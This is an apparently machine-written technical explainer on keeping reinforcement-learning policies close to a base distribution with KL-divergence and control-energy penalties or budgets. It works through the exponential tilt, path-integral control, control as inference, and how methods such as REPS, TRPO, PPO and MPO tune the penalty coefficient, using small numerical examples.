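# Keeping a Learned Policy Close to a Base Distribution: KL and Control-Energy Budgets and How They Are Tuned

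## Policies, base distributions and the KL divergence

Reinforcement learning is a family of methods in which a system tries actions, receives a numerical score (the reward), and is trained to make high-scoring actions more likely. A policy gives the probability of each action in each situation. For a robot, the situation might be a camera image and the action an arm movement. For a language model, the situation is a prompt and the action is a text, which the model generates one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time.

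Many training methods maximise reward while penalising the policy for departing from a fixed distribution, the base policy, which many papers call the reference policy. The usual measure of departure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which Solomon Kullback and Richard Leibler introduced in 1951. For a language model, the base policy is normally the model before reinforcement learning. In other work it is random noise, or the motion of a physical system with no control applied, in which case the penalty takes the form of control energy. Designers can fix the weight of the penalty, or they can fix a budget for the departure and let the weight adjust.

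In a simple example, a policy faces a single situation and chooses among three actions, A, B and C, which earn rewards of 0, 1 and 2. The base policy picks them with probabilities 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, so it earns 0.4 on average. A policy that maximises reward alone always picks C and earns 2.

### Why stay near the base

The most common reason for not taking the 2 is that designers do not fully trust it. The reward used in training is usually a proxy, a measurable stand-in for what they want. For chatbots it often comes from a reward model, a network fitted to people's choices between pairs of answers. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, points out that these comparisons supervise only differences in score, and only on the answers that raters saw. Scores for all other answers are extrapolated. Staying near the base keeps the policy's answers roughly similar to those the raters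 judged. If C is a strange reply that the reward model overrates, a policy that always picks C earns high proxy reward without giving designers what they want. This is an example of over-optimisation, in which proxy reward keeps rising while true reward stalls or falls.

Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, argue that designers would need the KL penalty even with a perfect reward. Maximising expected reward puts all the probability on the single best text, however thoroughly training has explored the alternatives. They cite work on translation, summarisation, dialogue and code in which training on reward made the output less fluent or less varied. They concede that there is a case for wanting only the best output in a task such as translation, but reply that a full distribution lets users measure the model's uncertainty, and that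 the single most likely output is often poor.

Training on a new reward can also erode abilities that the reward doesn't measure. In *Lecture 10* of a course on training language models, Lambert reports an experiment in which the loss of earlier skills correlated closely with the divergence between the base and trained models (R² = 0.96), even though the divergence was measured only on the new task. This correlation suggests that capping the divergence is sensible, but it doesn't show that a cap would protect any particular skill.

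### Entropy and the two directions of divergence

The entropy of a policy π measures how spread out its choices are:

H(π) = −Σ π(a) log π(a)

Entropy is zero for a policy that always takes the same action, and it reaches its maximum, log n, when all n actions are equally likely. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. The base distribution in the example has an entropy of 0.80 nats, compared with a maximum of 1.10.

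The KL divergence of π from a base π₀ is

KL(π‖π₀) = Σ π(a) log [π(a) / π₀(a)]

The KL divergence is the average log-ratio of an action's probabilities under π and the base distribution, over actions drawn from π. It is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions agree. It is not a true distance, because swapping the distributions can change its value, and because the divergence after two successive changes to a policy can exceed the sum of the divergences for each change. For a text, the log-ratio is the sum of the log-ratios of its tokens, so small changes per token can add up to a large divergence over a long answer.

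The order matters because the distribution written first supplies the samples. KL(π‖π₀) is large when the policy often does things that the base rarely does, and infinite if the policy does something to which the base gives probability zero. KL(π₀‖π) is large when the policy has nearly stopped doing things that the base does, and infinite if it never does one of them. For a policy that always picks C, KL(π‖π₀) is log 10 = 2.30 nats and KL(π₀‖π) is infinite. *Future Policy Approximation for Offline Reinforcement Learning in LLM Reasoning* (2025) notes that the need for samples often determines which order is used. Online training, in which the policy generates its own data, commonly uses KL(π‖π₀), while a method that learns from a fixed set of the base's outputs can use KL(π₀‖π).

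Papers usually call KL(π‖π₀) the reverse or "mode-seeking" divergence and KL(π₀‖π) the forward or "mode-covering" one. These labels can mislead, because a policy that collapses onto one mode of the base still has a positive reverse divergence. *TMPO* (2026), a paper on training image generators, describes a policy under the reverse divergence as able to collapse onto one mode "without penalty", since an action with probability zero adds nothing to the sum. That is true of the single term, but the removed probability goes to other actions and increases their terms. Dropping B from the base and sharing its probability between A and C in proportion gives a divergence of 0.22 nats, and dropping everything except A gives 0.36. The divergence is small when the policy narrows onto what the base already favoured.

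Entropy turns out to be a special case. If the base is the uniform distribution u over n actions, every π₀(a) is 1/n, and the definition gives

KL(π‖u) = log n − H(π)

A policy's KL divergence from the uniform distribution over n actions is log n minus the policy's entropy. Since log n is constant, maximising entropy is equivalent to minimising this divergence. *Equivalence Between Policy Gradients and Soft Q-Learning* (2017) uses this identity to recover the standard entropy bonus from a KL penalty. Maximum-entropy reinforcement learning, which rewards a policy for its entropy, weighted by a temperature α, is therefore KL-penalised learning with a uniform base distribution.

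### The penalised problem and the exponential tilt

The penalised problem is to choose π to maximise

E[r] − β KL(π‖π₀)

where E[r] is the average reward under π and the coefficient β is the price, in reward, of one nat of divergence. At β = 1, always picking C earns 2 and pays 2.30, for a total of −0.30. Leaving the base alone would have been better, at 0.4.

Something in between is better still. In Zhao's derivation, a Lagrange multiplier c keeps the probabilities summing to one, and the derivative with respect to each π(a) must vanish:

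r(a) − β (log [π(a) / π₀(a)] + 1) + c = 0

Only the reward and the log-ratio vary from action to action. The log-ratio must therefore equal r(a)/β plus a constant, and taking exponentials gives the optimum, q:

q(a) = π₀(a) exp(r(a)/β) / Z

where Z is whatever number makes the probabilities sum to one. This is the exponential tilt of the base. At β = 1 the three unnormalised weights are 0.7 × 1, 0.2 × 2.718 and 0.1 × 7.389; they sum to 1.983, and dividing by that gives the middle row below.

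| β | A | B | C | KL from base (nats) | Mean reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| very large (the base) | 0.700 | 0.200 | 0.100 | 0 | 0.40 |
| 2 | 0.538 | 0.253 | 0.209 | 0.07 | 0.67 |
| 1 | 0.353 | 0.274 | 0.373 | 0.34 | 1.02 |
| 0.5 | 0.092 | 0.193 | 0.715 | 1.21 | 1.62 |
| near 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2.30 | 2.00 |

Each extra point of reward multiplies an action's odds by exp(1/β), regardless of the action's probability under the base. Korbak and colleagues read the formula as Bayes' rule, with the base as the prior and exp(r/β) as the evidence. An action with zero probability under the base therefore keeps zero probability. Zhao notes that language models rarely give any text a probability of exactly zero, though that probability can be extremely small.

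The penalised objective can also be written as β log Z − β KL(π‖q). The first term does not depend on π, so maximising the objective means minimising KL(π‖q). The maximum is at π = q, and any other policy falls short of it by β times its divergence from q.

These results depend on the direction of the divergence. *EMA Policy Gradient* (2026) derives the optimum for both penalised objectives. When the penalty is KL(π₀‖π), the optimum is β π₀(a) / (c − r(a)), where c again makes the probabilities sum to one. At β = 1 the probabilities in the example are 0.319, 0.167 and 0.514, so the policy picks C about 51% of the time instead of 37%. A value of β that works for one direction does not work for the other.

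### From a price to a budget

The constrained problem fixes a divergence budget k instead of the penalty coefficient β, and maximises E[r] subject to KL(π‖π₀) ≤ k. Yang, Salamatian and colleagues (2024), in *Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment*, prove that its solution is unique and is again an exponential tilt of the base, with β set so that the divergence is exactly k. They also show that any policy that stays within the budget and comes within ε of the best possible reward has a divergence of at most ε/β from this solution.

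The divergence of the tilt falls as β rises, so each binding budget corresponds to one β. If s = 1/β, the divergence grows with s at the rate s × Var(r), where Var(r) is the variance of reward under the tilted policy. This rate is positive unless all the rewards are equal. In the example, the divergence ranges from 0 to 2.30 nats. A budget of 0.335 nats gives β = 1, and a budget above 2.30 nats does not bind. Mean reward grows with s at the rate Var(r), so the reward gained per extra nat is exactly β. The figures in the table roughly match this, with a gain of about 1.3 per nat from β = 2 to β = 1 and about 0.7 per nat from β = 1 to β = 0.5.

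The two problems have the same solutions, but a fixed β and a fixed budget behave differently when the rewards change. If the designers double all the rewards and leave β at 1, they get the policy in the β = 0.5 row, whereas a budget in nats would have kept the policy the same. The divergence also depends on which outcomes are rewarded. Phan, Mackey and Alvarez-Melis (2026), in *Universal Bounds for Self-Normalized Kullback-Leibler Estimation*, fixed a base over eight outcomes and varied which ones had high rewards. At a given tilt strength, the divergence stayed fairly small when the rewarded outcomes were already likely and was substantially larger when they were rare. The same happens with the three actions. If A earns 2 and C earns 0, the divergence at β = 1 is 0.11 nats instead of 0.34. A language model with one β for all prompts will therefore drift much further on some prompts than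 on others, and holding every prompt to the same budget would require a separate β for each.

(Notation is a trap here. In Phan and colleagues β multiplies the reward, and *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) writes the penalty with a coefficient of 1/β. In both, a larger β means a weaker hold.)

Designers who choose a budget seldom know which β goes with it, so they let training find it. A multiplier update raises β when the measured divergence is over budget and lowers it when there is room to spare:

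new β = β + η (KL − k)

with a small step size η and a floor at zero. Suppose k = 0.335, η = 1 and β starts at 2. The divergence is only 0.07, so β drops to 1.74, then to 1.50 and 1.30, and it settles at 1. Other names for this are dual ascent and Lagrangian tuning. The toy version is kinder than practice, since it uses the exact tilt at every step. In real training the policy lags behind the current β and the divergence is a noisy estimate, which is a reason to adjust slowly.

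### Three anchors

The second argument of the KL divergence can be a trusted base distribution, the policy's own previous version, or uniform noise. These choices have quite different effects, although the formulas look almost identical.

Penalizing divergence from the previous version of the policy gives a trust region, a limit on how far one update may move the policy. The purpose is stability, since data from the old policy is a poor guide to a very different new one. *Behavior Priors for Efficient Reinforcement Learning* (2020) observes that an anchor of this kind limits the change at each iteration but need not constrain the final solution. In the example, suppose the base is the first anchor and the optimum at β = 1 in each round becomes the next anchor. The first three steps measure 0.34, 0.27 and 0.10 nats, but the divergence from the original base grows from 0.34 to 1.21 to 1.83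 nats. By the tenth round, the policy picks C more than 99.9% of the time.

In practice, a trust region slows a policy's drift from its starting point but does not cap it. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) reports that the implicit penalty in PPO, a widely used training algorithm, makes the divergence from the initial policy grow much more slowly, although the penalty is measured only against a recent policy. *Unifying Stable Optimization and Reference Regularization in RLHF* (2026) uses two penalties, one for moving away from the policy that produced the samples and one for moving away from the reference.

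When the base distribution is uniform, the KL penalty amounts to an entropy bonus. According to *Information asymmetry in KL-regularized RL* (2019), this bonus is meant to keep the policy from collapsing onto one action, increase exploration, and help the policy cope with disturbances. The same paper describes a uniform base distribution as a less obvious choice when the set of actions is large. *Trust-PCL* (2017) combines an entropy bonus with a trust region and finds that the bonus helps exploration and the trust region helps stability.

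Neither of them depends on the base distribution. *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* (2025) derives the optimum for a language model under an entropy bonus alone, which is proportional to exp(r/α). At α = 1 the three actions get probabilities of 0.090, 0.245 and 0.665. These don't reflect the base's strong preference for A, and the policy is 1.13 nats from the base. For a language model, uniform noise is a random string of tokens. A reward model has probably learned very little about such strings, so an entropy bonus, if anything, pulls the policy towards outputs where the reward model is least reliable.

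Staying close to the base preserves trusted behaviour only if the base is fixed and trusted, and it preserves the base's faults in the same way. For example, at β = 1 the tilted policy still picks A 35% of the time, even though A earns no reward.

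## 2004–2012: control cost as divergence from uncontrolled motion

The natural base distribution for a physical system is how it moves when nobody controls it. A drifting boat has some probability of being at each nearby point a minute from now, and running the motor changes those probabilities. Between 2004 and 2012, control theorists found that a class of hard planning problems becomes much easier to solve if the control cost is the KL divergence from uncontrolled motion. Their papers minimise costs, which are negative rewards.

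### Choosing the next-state distribution

In an ordinary sequential decision problem, the controller picks an action from a list, and the action determines how likely each next state is. Todorov, in *Linearly-solvable Markov decision problems* (2006), dropped the list and let the controller pick the next-state probabilities directly. Left alone, a system in state x moves to x′ with probability p(x′|x). These probabilities are the passive dynamics. The controller replaces them with u(x′|x), and each step costs

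q(x) + KL(u(·|x) ‖ p(·|x))

where q(x) measures how undesirable the state is. A move that the passive dynamics rule out would make the divergence infinite, so the controller can't jump straight to its goal.

Todorov also describes the divergence as a payment. Before each step, the controller sets a price of log [u(x′|x) / p(x′|x)] for every possible next state x′. The price is positive for states the controller has made more likely and negative for those it has made less likely. The controller pays the price of the state that occurs, or collects it if the price is negative, and the KL divergence is its average payment.

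Let v(x) be the cost-to-go, the lowest expected total cost from x onwards. It satisfies

v(x) = q(x) + min over u of Σ u(x′|x) { log [u(x′|x) / p(x′|x)] + v(x′) }

Now define z(x) = exp(−v(x)), which is large where the future is cheap. The minimisation over u is the KL-penalised problem again, with β = 1 and −v as the reward, so its solution is the exponential tilt

u*(x′|x) = p(x′|x) z(x′) / G(x)

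where G(x) = Σ p(x′|x) z(x′). The optimal control is therefore the passive dynamics reweighted by z. Putting u* back leaves v(x) = q(x) − log G(x), and exponentiating gives

z(x) = exp(−q(x)) Σ p(x′|x) z(x′)

This equation is linear in z and has no minimisation left in it, so a standard linear solver can handle it.

Suppose an uncontrolled walker at a junction takes either of two exits with equal probability. One exit has a cost of 0 and the other has a cost of 3. Their z values are 1 and exp(−3) = 0.050, so G = 0.525, and the probability of taking the zero-cost exit rises to 0.5 / 0.525, or about 95%.

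| Probability of the free exit | Expected exit cost | KL (nats) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 (no control) | 1.50 | 0 | 1.50 |
| 0.953 (optimal) | 0.14 | 0.50 | 0.64 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.69 | 0.69 |

Removing the last 5% of risk would lower exit costs by 0.14 but add 0.19 nats. Todorov's *Efficient computation of optimal actions* (2009) gives a similar example with a fair coin. If heads costs 1 and tails costs 0, the best controller still lets heads come up 27% of the time.

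Linearity helps more when there are several steps. For example, the walker might start in a room before the junction, from which, uncontrolled, it goes with equal probability to the junction or to a corridor that leads only to a free exit. The junction has z = 0.525 and the corridor has z = 1, so the room has z = 0.762 and a cost-to-go of 0.27. The optimal controller sends the walker to the corridor 66% of the time.

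One can also find z for the room without solving for any control. Three quarters of uncontrolled walks end at a free exit and a quarter at the costly one, so z is 0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × 0.050, which is again 0.762. Todorov shows that this holds generally: z(x) is the average of exp(−total state cost) over uncontrolled paths from x. One can therefore estimate the optimal cost from runs of the uncontrolled system.

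Todorov tested the linear method on a map of 190,914 internet routers, where it found shortest path lengths about five times faster than a dynamic programming method written for the same task. He did not compare it thoroughly with dedicated shortest-path algorithms.

### Noise as temperature

Kappen, in *A linear theory for control of non-linear stochastic systems* (2004), had already found a linear equation of this kind for systems that move continuously in time. In one dimension the state x follows

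dx = (b(x, t) + u) dt + dξ

where b is the drift of the uncontrolled system, u is the control, and dξ is Gaussian noise with variance ν dt. The controller pays ½Ru² per unit of time, plus costs that depend on where the system goes and where it ends up. If J(x, t) is the cost-to-go, the best control is u = −(1/R) ∂J/∂x. It pushes towards lower J, and pushes harder when control is cheap.

Substituting this control into the equation for J leaves a squared gradient, −(1/2R)(∂J/∂x)², which makes the equation nonlinear. Kappen, in *Path integrals and symmetry breaking for optimal control theory* (2005), removes it by writing J = −β log ψ. (He calls the constant λ. It is written β here because it turns out to be the price of one nat.) The squared gradient becomes

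−(β² / 2R) (ψ′/ψ)²

where a prime means a derivative in x. The noise contributes ½ν ∂²J/∂x², which expands to

−(βν / 2) ψ″/ψ + (βν / 2) (ψ′/ψ)²

The squared terms cancel if β = Rν, and what remains is linear in ψ.

In one dimension, some β always satisfies this condition. In several dimensions, R and ν are matrices, and their product must be a multiple of the identity. The penalty on control must then be large in directions with little noise and small in directions with a lot of it. The condition rules out any control in a direction with no noise, because such control would produce motion that the uncontrolled system never makes, and the KL divergence would be infinite.

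The solution of the linear equation is

J = −β log E₀[exp(−S/β)]

where E₀ averages over uncontrolled paths and S is the cost of a path, leaving out the cost of control. In physics, an expression of this form is a free energy and β is the temperature. With R fixed, β is proportional to ν, so more noise means a higher temperature. As the noise shrinks, J approaches the cost of the single cheapest path, including the control needed to follow it. With more noise, many paths contribute.

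The formula also suggests a way to compute the control by simulating uncontrolled paths, weighting each by exp(−S/β), and averaging the directions in which the noise first pushed them. This works badly when few random paths succeed. In a test where a particle had to pass through one of two slits, Kappen simulated 100,000 uncontrolled paths per starting point and got errors of up to about 6 in the cost-to-go. With 100 paths guided by an approximate solution, the errors were at most about 0.1.

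Noise can change which plan is best. Kappen's example is a drunken spider that can walk home over a narrow bridge or the long way around a lake. It should take the bridge if there is little noise, but go around if there is enough noise that it would almost certainly fall in.

It can also change when the controller should commit to a plan. Suppose a particle must pass through a slit at x = 1 or x = −1 after a remaining time T. Kappen finds that the optimal control is

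u = [tanh(x/νT) − x] / T

The tanh term has a simple meaning. Among uncontrolled particles that start at x and reach one of the slits, it is the average position of the slit they reach. The controller steers towards this average. Near the centre, tanh(x/νT) is roughly x/νT, so

u ≈ (x/T) (1/νT − 1)

The control changes sign at νT = 1, pushing the particle towards the centre above this value and towards the nearer slit below it. With ν = 1 and x = 0.5, the control is −0.13 at T = 2 and +0.52 at T = 0.5. A controller that ignored the noise would already push towards the nearer slit at T = 2, with a control of +0.25, but that early push would be mostly wasted because the noise still has time to carry the particle to either side.

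Kappen calls this change symmetry breaking because, above the critical level, the cost-to-go has one minimum midway between the slits, and below it, two minima. The threshold νT = 1 is specific to this example. He notes that in other problems the best control could switch between waiting and committing several times.

### Control energy as a divergence between paths

Todorov penalizes KL divergence and Kappen penalizes the square of the control, but the two penalties are the same for systems with Gaussian noise. Kappen, Gómez and Opper show this by dividing time into short steps in *Optimal control as a graphical model inference problem* (2009; final version 2012).

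Take one step of length h from the state x, and let e be the movement that remains after subtracting the drift b h. Without control, e is Gaussian with mean 0 and variance νh. With control, it has mean uh and the same variance. The log-ratio of the two densities is

[e² − (e − uh)²] / (2νh) = ue/ν − u²h/(2ν)

The KL divergence averages this over samples from the controlled process, where e = uh + ε and the noise ε has mean zero. Substituting for e gives

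uε/ν + u²h/(2ν)

The controller chooses u before the noise arrives, so the term uε/ν averages to zero and each step contributes u²h/(2ν). The log-ratio for a whole path is the sum over its steps. As h shrinks, the sum becomes an integral:

KL(controlled paths ‖ uncontrolled paths) = (1/ν) E[∫ ½u² dt]

The expectation on the right is the control energy, so the path divergence is the control energy divided by the noise variance. In continuous time, Girsanov's theorem, which describes how the probabilities of random paths change when the drift changes, gives the log-ratio directly. *Bridging Control, Inference, Transport, and Thermodynamics* (2026) and *Stochastic Quantization as Optimal Control* (2026) both derive the identity this way, and in both the term linear in the noise averages to zero.

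A constant push of u = 1 for one unit of time has an energy of ½. If the noise variance is 1, the divergence is 0.5 nats. If the variance is 0.25, the divergence is 2 nats, because noise alone would rarely produce so much movement.

Multiplying the identity by Rν turns its right-hand side into Kappen's control cost, E[∫ ½Ru² dt]. His cost is therefore a KL penalty with coefficient β = Rν. The condition for linearity ties R to the noise because, in several dimensions, a quadratic cost with any other shape isn't a multiple of the divergence. If R is fixed, the KL coefficient changes with the noise level.

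The identity requires both processes to have the same noise variance and the same starting distribution. If the variances differ, the path divergence in continuous time is infinite, because the variance can be determined from even a short stretch of path. If the starting distributions differ, the divergence between them adds to the total, as in *One for All, All for One* (2026). The control also must not be too large. *Rare Event Analysis via Stochastic Optimal Control* (2026) uses Novikov's condition, which requires the average of exp(½∫u²/ν dt) to be finite, in a version that also covers processes that stop at a random time.

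Many papers measure the control in units of the noise, so that a control u adds √ν u to the drift. The divergence is then E[∫ ½u² dt], with no division by the variance.

### Paths and endpoints

Often only the end of the path matters. In the flow policies of 2026, for which control energy goes by the name of kinetic energy, the endpoint is the action and the rest of the path is internal computation. The path divergence splits into two parts:

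KL(paths) = KL(endpoints) + average KL(paths given their endpoint)

The last term can't be negative, so the endpoint divergence is at most the path divergence. *Stochastic Optimal Control Sampling for Diffusion Inverse Problems* (2026) applies this bound to a diffusion model, a generator that turns noise into data through many small steps. Limiting the control energy therefore limits how far the output distribution can move from the original model's. The bound holds for anything computed from the path, and *One for All, All for One* uses it for outputs assembled from several diffusion processes.

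Path divergence can be a very loose upper bound on endpoint divergence. If a particle has no drift and a noise variance of 1, applying u = 1 for half a unit of time and then u = −1 for another half gives the same endpoint distribution as no control, because the two pushes cancel. The endpoint divergence is therefore zero, but the energy is ½ and the path divergence is 0.5 nats. Pushing ten times as hard in each direction raises the path divergence to 50 nats without changing the endpoint distribution.

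A steady push of u = 1 for the whole unit of time also has a path divergence of 0.5 nats. It shifts the endpoint's mean by 1, so the endpoint divergence is 0.5 nats too and the bound is exact. The bound is also exact for the optimal control from a fixed starting point when all costs other than the control cost fall at the end. The optimal tilt then depends only on the endpoint, so paths that reach the same endpoint keep their relative probabilities. In such a problem, a gap between the two divergences means that the controller is wasting energy on changing how paths reach their endpoints. An energy budget therefore caps the change in the output, but high energy use doesn't prove that the output has changed much.

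### Control as inference

Todorov applies the KL divergence one step at a time. Kappen and colleagues apply it to whole paths. Let q be the distribution of uncontrolled paths, p the distribution under control, and C(path) the total state cost of a path. The controller minimises

KL(p‖q) + E_p[C]

and the solution is again an exponential tilt,

p*(path) = q(path) exp(−C(path)) / Z

with a minimum cost of −log Z. In the example with the extra room, Z is 0.762, and the probability of ending at the costly exit falls from 25% to 0.25 × 0.050 / 0.762, or 1.6%. Working step by step gives the same answer, since the walker reaches the junction 34% of the time and then takes the costly exit 4.7% of the time.

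As with single actions, the tilt can be read as Bayes' rule, so finding the best control is equivalent to inferring which paths are probable given evidence that favours low cost. Statisticians already had approximate methods for such inference when exact calculation requires too much computation, and Kappen and colleagues could apply them directly to control.

They tested two of these methods on a block-stacking puzzle in which the uncontrolled system moves blocks at random. Exact calculation quickly became impractical. A puzzle with four blocks and six locations needed about 15 gigabytes of memory. Belief propagation, a fast approximate method, solved every puzzle with four locations but failed to converge on larger ones. The cluster variation method, which is slower, found a correct plan in every run that had a goal state.

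Their other test shows that the weight on divergence can change whether agents cooperate. Two hunters move on a 5 × 5 grid with a hare in each corner and a stag in the middle. A hare is worth 2 and one hunter can catch it alone. The stag is worth 10 but takes both hunters. Without control, each hunter wanders at random. At a weight of 10 per nat the hunters go for separate hares, and at 0.1 per nat they cooperate to catch the stag. Meeting at the stag takes a larger departure from random wandering, and at the higher weight the penalty for it outweighs the extra reward. In larger groups, the expected cost changed abruptly at a weight of about 1.

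### Randomness that the controller cannot choose

Todorov's controller sets the probability of every next state, so at the junction it can make the costly exit rare. A real agent usually controls only its own actions, not the random outcomes in its environment.

Suppose a coin toss that the agent can't influence decides between the free exit and the one that costs 3. The agent can gamble on the toss or leave by a third exit that always costs 1. The gamble costs 1.5 on average, so the sure exit is better. But the formula for z gives the gamble a cost of 0.64, as if the agent could bias the coin at a control cost. With a base policy that picks each option half the time, the resulting policy has the agent gamble 59% of the time.

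*Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference* (2018) traces this error to the inference step. Conditioning on a good outcome changes the probabilities of the environment's transitions as well as those of the agent's actions. The value of an action then depends on log E[exp(V)], where V is the value of the next state, so one very good outcome can outweigh several likely bad ones, and the resulting policies seek risk. Holding the environment's probabilities fixed and letting only the policy change corrects this by replacing log E[exp(V)] with the ordinary average E[V]. With this correction, the agent in the example gambles 38% of the time. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes the same correction and calls the optimism an artifact of exact inference.

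The problem disappears when the environment has no randomness of its own. This is true for a language model that writes an answer without outside tools, since each token it chooses is added directly to the text. Kappen's continuous systems are noisy but also avoid the problem, because in continuous time the control can produce the optimal distribution of paths by shifting the average movement, even though it can't reshape the noise.

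That result requires control and noise to act in the same directions. A boat with a motor that pushes only forwards, in a wind that also blows from the side, doesn't meet this requirement. Todorov considers this a more significant restriction than the KL cost. Kappen and colleagues add that many control problems with given actions and costs have no uncontrolled process that would turn the control cost into a KL divergence.

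A KL problem can sometimes approximate a problem with ordinary actions. Todorov took a machine-repair problem, built a KL problem with matching costs and transition probabilities, and solved it. He then replaced each optimal next-state distribution with the nearest one that a real action could produce. The resulting policy did 0.9% worse than the true optimum, compared with 64% worse for a random policy. He had no theoretical bound on the error, so the approximation may be less accurate on other problems.

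Even where the method applies exactly, the system's noise determines the relative cost of control in different directions. Lefebvre and Crevecoeur (2020), in *On Entropy Regularized Path Integral Control for Trajectory Optimization*, call this link a fundamental limitation. They instead propose methods based on entropy regularisation, in which the randomness comes from the policy and designers can adjust it separately from the control cost.

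## 2010–2019: computing the temperature from a target

The effect of a fixed penalty coefficient depends on the scale of the rewards, so a value that suits one task may be a hundred times too large for another. The right value can also change during training as the policy's rewards increase. Between 2010 and 2019, researchers increasingly chose a target for the divergence or the entropy instead, and had the algorithm compute the coefficient from that target.

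### Relative entropy policy search

Peters, Mülling and Altün (2010), in *Relative Entropy Policy Search*, started from a problem with learning from limited data. A policy that always takes the best action seen so far stops trying the others and may settle early on a poor solution. It may also avoid a state altogether because the data happen to contain only bad actions there. Their method, REPS, maximises expected reward while keeping the new distribution of states and actions within k nats of the observed one. (Papers usually write this limit as ε or δ.)

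The derivation is easiest to follow in a single situation. Let π₀ be the distribution of actions in the data, and let β be the multiplier that goes with the limit:

L = Σ π(a) r(a) + β (k − KL(π‖π₀))

For a fixed β, the best policy is the exponential tilt, with Z as its normalising constant. Its divergence is E[r]/β − log Z. Substituting this into L cancels the expected reward and leaves the dual function, which depends only on β:

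g(β) = βk + β log Σ π₀(a) exp(r(a)/β)

No policy within the limit can earn more than g(β), whatever the value of β, and the minimum of g is the most that such a policy can earn. The slope of g shows where the minimum lies:

g′(β) = k + log Z − E[r]/β = k − KL

The slope of g is zero when the tilted policy's divergence is exactly k, so minimising g gives the penalty coefficient that corresponds to this limit. Many later papers call this coefficient the temperature and write it as η.

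In the example with actions A, B and C and a limit of 0.335 nats, g is 1.20 at β = 2, 1.02 at β = 1 and 1.18 at β = 0.5. The minimum is at β = 1, where the tilted policy's mean reward is also 1.02. Each step of gradient descent on g changes β by a small multiple of KL − k, which is the multiplier update. REPS minimises g with a standard optimiser before each change of policy, instead of taking one small step at a time.

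With many states, the policy must also satisfy the condition that it can be in a state only as often as its own actions lead there. This condition adds one multiplier per state, V(s), which acts as a value function, an estimate of how good each state is. The reward r(a) in the formulas becomes r(s, a) + E[V(s′)] − V(s), which measures how much better an action is than expected for its state. REPS minimises g over β and V together.

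REPS learned faster than two policy-gradient methods on three small test problems. In simulated table tennis, where it learned to select strokes, the success rate rose from about 24% to 39%, and a better starting policy raised it to as much as 59%. Users still had to choose the limit by judgement. Peters and colleagues say the choice depends on the problem and the number of samples, and that too large a value can destroy the policy.

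### A limit on each update

Schulman, Levine and colleagues (2015), in *Trust Region Policy Optimization*, began with a penalty and ended with a limit. Their method, TRPO, uses data from the old policy to estimate how well a new one would do. They proved that performance never falls if each update maximises the estimate minus C times the largest divergence in any state, where

C = 4Aγ / (1 − γ)²

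Here A is the largest advantage, the most by which any action is better or worse than the policy's average in that state. The discount factor γ makes later rewards count for less. At γ = 0.99, C is 39,600 times A, and a penalty that large would barely let the policy change. Lower coefficients allow larger steps, but Schulman and colleagues found it hard to choose one reliably.

TRPO instead limits the average of KL(old‖new) over the visited states to k per update. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, sets out the calculation. For a small change Δ in the network's parameters, the divergence is roughly ½ΔᵀFΔ, where the matrix F measures how sensitive the policy is to each parameter. If G is the gradient of the estimated reward, the best direction is v = F⁻¹G, and the length of the step is

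√(2k / vᵀFv)

times v. This makes the approximate divergence exactly k. A line search then shortens the step if the true divergence turns out to be too large.

TRPO used the limit k = 0.01 in all of the simulated robot experiments. Schulman and colleagues also ran a version with a fixed multiplier, choosing the best step size from a range of values. Both versions did well on the two easier problems, but only TRPO learned to make a hopping robot and a walking robot move forward. This is fairly direct evidence that a fixed limit can work on problems where a fixed multiplier fails.

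Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, went back to a penalty and adjusted its coefficient, β, to keep the KL divergence near a target. After each update, the algorithm measures the divergence from the previous policy. It doubles β if the divergence is more than 1.5 times the target, halves β if the divergence is less than the target divided by 1.5, and otherwise leaves β unchanged.

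For a target of 0.01 nats, the acceptable range is therefore 0.0067 to 0.015. Suppose β is 1 and an update moves the policy by 0.02 nats. β then doubles to 2, and it stays there if the next update moves the policy by 0.012 nats. A β that starts a hundred times too small needs about seven doublings to correct, so the starting value matters little. The factors 1.5 and 2 are rules of thumb, and the results were not very sensitive to them.

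PPO also has a version with no penalty, which clips the objective so that an update gains nothing by changing an action's probability by more than a set fraction, such as 20%. Schulman and colleagues compared the versions on seven simulated robot tasks, with three runs on each, and scaled the scores so that a random policy got 0 and the best result got 1.

| Method | Settings tried | Average score |
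|---|---|---|
| No penalty or clipping | none | −0.39 |
| Fixed β | 0.3 to 10 | 0.62 to 0.72 |
| Adaptive β | targets of 0.003 to 0.03 nats | 0.68 to 0.74 |
| Clipping | 10% to 30% | 0.70 to 0.82 |

Some restraint was clearly necessary. But the best adaptive setting beat the best fixed one by only 0.02, and a single fixed β did reasonably well across all seven tasks. These results support targets much less strongly than TRPO's did. Clipping did best and became the usual form of PPO. A gentler version of the adaptive rule was later used in language-model training, where it tracks the divergence from the initial model.

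### Maximum a posteriori policy optimisation

Abdolmaleki, Springenberg and colleagues (2018), in *Maximum a Posteriori Policy Optimisation*, combined a dual function like the one in REPS with neural networks trained on stored experience. They too preferred to set a limit on the divergence rather than a weight, because the relative scale of reward and divergence is arbitrary.

Their method, MPO, first reweights the old policy's actions:

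q(a|s) ∝ π_old(a|s) exp(Q(s, a)/β)

where Q(s, a) is the expected total reward after taking action a in state s. To find β, it minimises

βk + β × (average over states of log Σ π_old(a|s) exp(Q(s, a)/β))

The same β applies to every state, so k limits only the average divergence across states. The divergence is larger in states where the actions differ greatly in value.

MPO then trains the policy network to imitate q, under a separate limit on KL(old‖new) that keeps the network from overfitting to a few samples. KL in this direction also discourages the new policy from dropping actions the old one takes, which helps keep its randomness from collapsing. Abdolmaleki and colleagues report that this limit made learning much more stable.

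MPO used the same settings on 18 simulated control tasks. When the researchers replaced its automatic limit with an entropy bonus whose weight they set by hand, it performed well when they tuned the weight for each task. The weight that was best on average made learning unstable on some tasks.

Other methods use the same dual function. *V-MPO* (2019), which learns from fresh data, turns it into a training loss for the temperature. *Relative Entropy Regularized Policy Iteration* (2018) also solves for the temperature because it is hard to tune by hand.

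### Why small steps can add up to a large drift

All these methods measure divergence from the latest policy or the latest data. Like any trust region, they therefore slow the policy's drift from its starting point but don't limit the total drift.

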